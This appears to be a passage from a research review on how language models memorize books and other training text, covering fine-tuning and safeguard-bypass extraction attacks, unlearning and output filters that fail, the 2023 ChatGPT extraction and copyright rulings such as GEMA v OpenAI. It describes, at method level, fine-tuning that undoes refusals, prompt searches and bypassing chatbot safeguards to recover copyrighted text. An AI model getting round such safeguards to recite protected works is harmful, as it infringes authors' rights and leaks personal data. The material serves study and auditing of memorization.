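| Book | GPT-4o, aligned | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned | Longest run, GPT-4o fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% | 63.3% | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 57.2% | 467 words |
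| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% | 425 words |
| *Sapiens* | 8.5% | 68.1% | 85.1% | 74.4% | 327 words |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 17 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 29.0% | 26.1% | 15 words |

For many books, the coverage figures overstate the extent of the copying. A match of five consecutive words is weak evidence of memorization, and with 100 attempts at each excerpt, a model that imitates novels well will match many short phrases by chance. *The Love Hypothesis* reached 43% coverage with no matching run longer than 17 words.

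Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by comparing books with outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. The average coverage was 11.1%. The aligned GPT-4o's coverage on the real books was lower, at 7.4%, so it showed no sign of memorization on this measure. But 11.1% is probably too low a baseline for the fine-tuned results, because outputs about an unrelated book have different characters and events. A better baseline would be a novel published after the models' training, summarized and tested in the same way, but all 81 books came out before the models' training data ended.

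The long runs are much stronger evidence, because nobody writes the same 425 words as Margaret Atwood by chance. In the group fine-tuned on Murakami, 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of at least 50 words, which is very roughly 3% of an average book. Such runs covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. As in the measurements of open models, a few famous books account for much of the clear copying. Coverage also rose with a book's number of Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70).

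### Whether fine-tuning added the text

For the long runs, it is hard to believe that fine-tuning taught the models the text instead of revealing what they already contained. The books under test were not in the fine-tuning data, and a model can't learn hundreds of consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale* from Murakami's novels. When Liu and colleagues used five other randomly chosen training authors, coverage differed from the Murakami results by only about 3% on average, so the choice of author hardly mattered.

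The summaries are a more plausible source, because they kept characters' names and described events in their original order. Liu and colleagues compared each summary with its excerpt in four ways, including shared words and similarity of meaning. None of these measures predicted the length of the runs the models reproduced (all the correlations were within 0.09 of zero). Many runs also came from a different part of the book than the one summarized, so the summary can't have supplied their wording. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt.

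Another possibility is that any training on this task would have raised the scores. To test this, Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and with 5,736 short stories written by a language model. They tested the fine-tuned models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models trained on Woolf reproduced about as much as those trained on Murakami. The models trained on the synthetic stories had only slightly higher coverage than before fine-tuning and almost no long runs.

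So the task alone is not enough. Liu and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning data has to overlap with the original training data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly do and newly generated stories do not. On this view, training on familiar text restores the model's access to other text it has stored. A related explanation is that models trained on Woolf or Murakami learn to recite because reciting produces the right answer, while models trained on new stories have nothing to recite. Under either explanation, the long runs from Atwood's novel must already have been in the weights.

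But the synthetic stories also differ from the novels in style. They come from a collection of deliberately simple stories, and training on simple prose could move a model away from Atwood's style. Human-written fiction published after the models' training data ended would be a better control. Liu and colleagues also ran this control on only one book, which the models had memorized unusually well.

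### Where the books came from and why it matters in court

The three models reproduced largely the same books (correlations of at least 0.90) and even the same words. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the developers used much of the same training data. To see whether ordinary web pages could be the source, they searched for the longest runs from each book in two web collections with more than 8 trillion tokens in total. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match. Ignoring capitals and punctuation reduced this to about 13%, so most of the long runs were on the web in some form. They also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirated collections. Full copies of the books are therefore a plausible source, but this doesn't show which developer used them.

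Developers have cited refusals and filters to defend themselves against copyright claims. Liu and colleagues, one of whom is a copyright scholar, argue that this defense is weaker if a paying customer can undo these safeguards by fine-tuning the model. In two US cases from 2025, about Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, the courts found that training on books could be fair use. According to Liu and colleagues, a key factor was that nobody had shown the models reproducing those books. They also point to a British case in which Getty Images lost part of its claim against Stability AI because the court found that the image model did not store its training data. Evidence of stored copies might have changed that result.

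### Instructions not to recite, and attempts at unlearning

Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the aligned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a standing instruction to withhold famous quotations, which is the simplest way to stop a chatbot from reciting them. The model refused to give one, but their automated search still found short prompts that produced it, as expected, since an instruction doesn't change the model's weights.

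They repeated the comparison with five quotations, all of which still had an adversarial compression ratio above 1. The ratio averaged 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it. A higher ratio means a shorter prompt, so these figures suggest that the instruction made the quotations easier to retrieve, but according to the paper's text it made them slightly harder to retrieve. The two averages may have been swapped. The ratios also seem to count only the tokens that the search added, not the fixed request for a quotation, so they are not comparable with the ratios for base models.

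Unlearning goes further than an instruction because it does change the weights. Its purpose is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without the cost of training again from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested one simple method on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors:

- First, they fine-tuned the model on all 4,000 pairs, so they knew that it had seen each answer.
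- They then chose 5% of the pairs and ran training in reverse on them, which lowers the probability of the true answers.
- As this went on, they checked how many of the chosen answers the model could still complete exactly, and how many had a compression ratio above 1.

After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the chosen answers exactly, but a considerable share were still compressible. An auditor who tested only for exact completion would have reported total success.

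A model may need to change only a few words of an answer to pass the completion test. In one example, the true answer to a question about an invented author's parents is that the father is a real estate agent and the mother is a doctor. After 20 steps, the model answered in a sentence of the same form, but made the father an environmental scientist and the mother an architect. It might really have forgotten the two facts and kept only the style of the answer. Since all the answers follow similar patterns, some of the remaining compressibility could also come from the style. Comparing their compressibility with that of answers about invented authors the model had never seen would show how much.

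Schwarzschild and colleagues also examined a Llama 2 chat model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. It no longer seemed able to answer simple questions about the books. But it could answer correctly in Russian, and it still assigned higher probabilities to true answers than to false ones. An automated search that had no information about the right answers got 57% of them from the original model and 50% after unlearning. The amount of Harry Potter text that was compressible fell only slightly.

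The drop from 57% to 50% may mean that unlearning removed a little. Most of this evidence is about facts, though, and a model can answer questions about Dumbledore without having memorized a page of the novels. The compressible text is more relevant to word-for-word memorization. These experiments from 2024 covered only a few early methods, so they don't show that newer methods fail too.

### Filters that block exact copies

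A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter for the GPT-Neo models in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Each time the model picks a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a 10-token sequence on a list taken from the training data. If so, the model has to pick a different token. To keep the check fast, the list held only sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile.

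With this filter, a model can't reproduce a 50-token suffix whose sequences are all on the list, so its memorization rate for such text is zero by design. But the filter has to change only about one token in ten, so if the model returns to the original text after each change, 45 of the 50 tokens can still match it.

Some outputs did stay very close to the original but passed the filter because they misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or used "&" for "and". Ippolito and colleagues stress that the models had no instructions to do this. When the filter blocks the most probable token, the next most probable is often a slightly different spelling, and the rest of the passage then follows as before.

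The filter did reduce copying overall. Without it, larger GPT-Neo models produced text much closer to the true suffix, as in the earlier surveys, but with it, average similarity barely changed with model size. Someone who saw only the filtered output might conclude that model size has no effect on memorization, although the weights were the same with and without the filter.

Ippolito and colleagues also measured near copies without any filter, using a standard score for overlapping words. When near copies counted as memorized, the total was up to twice that under exact matching, depending on the model and the passages. They warn that their cutoff for a near copy is somewhat arbitrary and that a human reader might disagree with some cases.

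GitHub's commercial programming assistant, Copilot, used a similar filter at the time. It blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code, but it missed near copies with small errors and memorized code that users asked for in a slightly different form. Filters can also affect research results. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response and named the book it had been about to recite, which lowered some of its scores.

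### When the text might really be gone

Further training on other data can still erase memorized text, as it did in the smaller Hubble model, which lost passages planted early in its training. Long or intensive alignment training might do the same, particularly in a small model and for a passage that occurred only a few times. A famous novel is much harder to erase from a very large model. Unlearning could also work if it lowered the probability of the whole passage and its near copies, not just the opening words.

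The best reference point is a model trained in the same way on the same data, but without the passage. If the text is really gone, the two models should be hard to tell apart in several tests:

- **Token probabilities.** Without the chat template, the later tokens of the suffix should be no more probable than in the reference model, even when the tester supplies the earlier ones. This would catch the refusing model in the invented example, whose later tokens all stay at 0.99.
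- **Near copies.** The total probability of slightly altered versions should have fallen as well.
- **Prompt searches.** A search with the same time limit should succeed no more often than it does on the reference model.
- **Further training.** After fine-tuning on unrelated text, the passage should not come back. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o would have failed this test on many books.

No single test is enough. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a developer can change a model's probabilities without changing what it writes under greedy decoding, so good results on the first test could be misleading. A search may fail only because it was done poorly. Since a reference model would usually cost too much to train, testers may have to compare the passage with similar text from after the training period, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

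The studies of Llama and Qwen did not include all of these checks, so it is still unclear whether the seven quotations that Qwen3 lost in alignment were gone from its weights or only harder to extract. The same is true of the parts of books that Llama 3.1 405B did not recover after fine-tuning.

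## Deployed chatbots

Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot usually have neither its weights nor its training data. They can only send messages and read the replies, so they are testing the whole service, including the developer's filters. Because they can't check replies against the training data, they also need another way to tell whether a reply copies it.

### A web corpus in place of the training data

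Nasr and colleagues used their nine-terabyte reference collection as a substitute for the unknown training data. They counted a 50-token string in a model's output as memorized if it occurred in the collection.

The result is a share of the model's output, so it is not comparable with a memorization rate and depends partly on what the tester asked the model to write.

The main error is undercounting, because searching the collection can't detect copies of text it doesn't contain. To see how much they were missing, Nasr and colleagues took 494 outputs from ChatGPT and searched for them on Google by hand. They found 150 on the web, but only 70 in their collection. Some of that gap may exist because the manual search also accepted nearly exact copies.

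A larger collection would reveal more memorized text, but how much more depends on what it contains. RedPajama makes up more than two of the nine terabytes, yet it revealed almost no memorized text that wasn't also found in the other parts. Nasr and colleagues estimated that doubling the collection would reveal about 20% more, assuming that the new text was similar to the old. That assumption would not hold for text from licensed archives or private documents.

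The opposite error, counting text as memorized when the model only predicted it, is less likely with 50-token strings, especially since Nasr and colleagues discarded repetitive ones such as lists of numbers. As with the open models, a match doesn't show whether the model learned a passage from the book itself or from a page that quotes it.

### ChatGPT in 2023

When Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, they used gpt-3.5-turbo, an aligned model. They asked it to continue short random snippets of text, much as they had done with base models. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, about 10,000 (0.02%) belonged to copied strings, a smaller share than for any other model they tested, including an OPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters (0.031%).

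OpenAI also offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a similar model that completes text instead of holding a conversation. At least 0.85% of its output was copied, over 40 times the chat model's share.

Nasr and colleagues then found a way to make the chat model write like a base model. The share of its output copied from training data rose about 150-fold, to roughly three times that of the completion model. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included complete poems, code and people's contact details. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorized examples in 16.9% of them.

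More than 93% of the recovered passages appeared only once in the output, which suggests that many others remained to be found. The total is very uncertain. A statistical estimate gave at least 1.5 million different 50-token strings, but the same method had badly underestimated the total for GPT-Neo 6B. If ChatGPT followed GPT-Neo's pattern, which nobody outside OpenAI could check, the total would be in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text.

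The researchers could also use the recovered passages to run a prefix completion test without the training data, because they now knew some of what the model had memorized. They took the 1,000 longest passages, gave each model all but the last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. The chat model completed 3.5% exactly and came within about five tokens on another 4%. The completion model completed 75% exactly, although the passages had been extracted from the chat model.

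The prefix completion test therefore missed more than nine in ten passages that the chat model had produced in response to other prompts. An auditor with only the chat model and its 3.5% score could easily have concluded that the model had memorized very little. The sample contained only passages that the chat model was known to have memorized, so the 75% is not a memorization rate for the training data as a whole.

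This result also helps interpret the gap between 0.02% and 0.85%. OpenAI has not published the size or training data of either model, so on its own the gap could reflect a difference other than alignment. But the two models had clearly memorized much of the same text. Nasr and colleagues think the models learned it before alignment, since their later training probably used different data.

The researchers discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August, and waited 90 days before publishing. The technique did not work on any other commercial model they tried. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it revealed a problem for auditors that doesn't depend on that flaw.

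### Novels from four commercial models

Nasr and colleagues collected whatever text ChatGPT produced. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover particular books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the tests in August and September 2025.

Researchers gave each model a few words from the opening of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 declined until the researchers bypassed their safeguards, which usually took far more attempts with GPT-4.1 than with Claude.

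To score the results, Ahmed and colleagues looked for long passages that appeared in both the output and the book, in the same order. They allowed small gaps within a passage but dropped any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The share recovered is the number of matching words in the remaining passages divided by the length of the book. This method is much stricter than counting five-word matches, as Liu and colleagues did in their fine-tuning study, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

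The table shows the share recovered for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the longest matching passage for four books.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards bypassed | yes | yes | no | no |
| *Harry Potter*, share recovered | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| *Harry Potter*, longest passage | 6,658 words | 821 words | 9,070 words | 6,337 words |
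| *Frankenstein*, longest passage | 8,732 words | 474 words | 448 words | 275 words |
| *The Hobbit*, longest passage | 8,835 words | 205 words | 571 words | 1,816 words |
| *A Game of Thrones*, longest passage | 1,091 words | none | 138 words | 836 words |

Claude produced at least 94% of each of *Harry Potter*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The first two are still under copyright in the United States. For three other books, the share was at least 32%. Most of the other tests recovered 10% or less, but a small share of a long novel can still be a lot of text. For example, Grok produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

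The attempts failed in several different ways:

- **No correct start.** None of the four models could continue *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012. The developers may not have used the book, or the models may have seen it without memorizing its opening.
- **A different story.** GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and similar events, but in its own words. No passage was long enough to count. (Copyright can cover more than exact wording, so such text might still matter in court.)
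- **A refusal partway through.** GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. Grok recited *Nineteen Eighty-Four* until the 24th request to continue, then refused.

GPT-4.1's 4.0% result mostly reflects the point at which it began to refuse. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from several books when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter. They also noticed that GPT-4.1 could refuse a request and later comply with an identical one. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence about what a user could obtain from the chatbot, and even weaker evidence about what its weights contain.

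As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. None of the models could continue it. The long matches are therefore unlikely to have come from general skill at writing fiction, which would be a poor explanation for a match of several thousand words anyway.

The results do not show which model memorized the most. Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model to get as much text as possible, and they mostly reported a single run per book. For Gemini, changing two settings made a large difference to how much of *Harry Potter* they recovered. Most of the books were also ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized unusually well, which favored high scores.

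The researchers told the four developers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, and these figures don't measure how well the newer models' safeguards work.

### What users can obtain in ordinary use

Copyright lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's refusal to recite a book should count in the developer's favor if the weights still contain the text. Some focus on what users can obtain in ordinary use, and others on what the weights contain.

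The largest US case on the subject combines lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors, newspapers and others. The main issue is whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a license. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both sides asked the judge to decide this issue without a trial. In November, the judge accepted 56 briefs from people and organizations outside the case. The companies say their models learn from works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers say the companies copied works without permission in order to build competing products.

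In one of these briefs, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) supports neither side. Fair use depends partly on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and Sag argues that this is "measured by outputs under realistic conditions". He also argues that technical copying is normally fair use if it doesn't communicate the author's original expression to a new audience or seriously harm the market for the work.

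By that standard, the books recovered from Gemini and Grok would presumably matter more than those recovered from Claude, because the researchers only had to ask for them. The passages from ChatGPT would matter little, since hardly any customer would have sent such prompts by accident.

Neither study measured ordinary use. Both set out to obtain training text, and even a plain request to continue a novel word for word is not typical. Mark Lemley, a copyright scholar, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that researchers have rarely studied how often models reproduce training data when nobody is trying to extract it. A court that wanted to judge chatbots by ordinary use would need to know how often this happens.

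### The Munich ruling on copies in the weights

A German court has treated text memorized in a model's weights as a copy in its own right. GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store particular texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the regional court in Munich*.

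The court ruled largely for GEMA on November 11, 2025. It found copying both in the model and in the output delivered to the user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). OpenAI could not shift responsibility for the output to its users because the prompts were simple (Thyagarajan, *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*).

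Since simple requests produced the lyrics, a court that looked only at ordinary use could also have ruled against OpenAI. A chatbot that refuses to give the lyrics although its weights contain them would be a harder case. If the weights themselves are a copy, that copy still exists when the chatbot refuses.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers might comply by filtering output, buying licenses or retraining future versions. But the court also ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A filter can block the lyrics in the output, but it does not change the model's weights.

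OpenAI appealed the ruling, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the Munich court again held, in a later case against the music generator Suno, that a model contains a copy if the original can be extracted from it. The English court in the Getty case had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model.

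### How easily the text comes out

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a position between these two. They think a court would probably find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. (Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the earlier cases, but had no clients when the article appeared.)

Lemley and Cooper's clearest example of a copy is *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, because the model reproduces it the same way every time. *Sandman Slim* is at the other extreme, since they could not extract it. Other works fall between the two and appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one output in 1,000 reproduces a passage and the other 999 are new text, Lemley and Cooper doubt that a court would say the passage was already stored in the model, because nobody would say that about the other 999 outputs.

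The argument's proponents acknowledge a weakness in it. Each of the 999 other outputs may have had a probability of one in 100 million, while the memorized passage had a probability of one in 1,000. Beam search may then produce the passage every time. With the same weights, extraction can therefore take one attempt or 1,000, depending on the decoding method.

The standard of "relatively little effort" is also hard to apply to the commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to meet it, since it produced three quarters of *Harry Potter* on request for $2.44. GPT-4.1 may not, because it produced only one chapter, and only after thousands of attempts to bypass its safeguards.

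Lemley and Cooper think that if a chatbot's safeguards make a memorized book very hard to obtain, a court might accept that the weights contain a copy but treat it as too trivial to count. They admit that this would extend current law. Customers can sometimes undo the safeguards by fine-tuning, as with GPT-4o, but that also changes the weights, so the model that outputs the book differs slightly from the one the public uses.

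In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Adi Haviv and colleagues reject the link between extraction and copying, arguing that extraction and prefix completion studies often fail to distinguish memorization, a technical property of a model, from copying in the legal sense. According to Lemley and Cooper, Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The signals contain information about what the person saw, but a recognizable image appears only after a separate system interprets them.

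Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under test writes the text itself. A prompt affects whether memorized text appears, but it doesn't supply the text. This argument is convincing for the books, where the researchers provided a few opening words and got thousands back, but less so when the prompt contains much of the answer.

Haviv and colleagues also suggest that most memorized text is generic or has little copyright protection. This is often true of licenses and other boilerplate, but not of the novels.

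Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based on what a model outputs, because a copy that nobody sees does an author little harm, but they do not think that is current US law. Their reading of the law also creates a problem for anyone who relies on a failed extraction. Whether the weights contain a text does not depend on what a tester can extract, but a court can judge only by the methods available at the time. If someone later finds an easier way to extract a book, the same weights could become an infringing copy without having changed.
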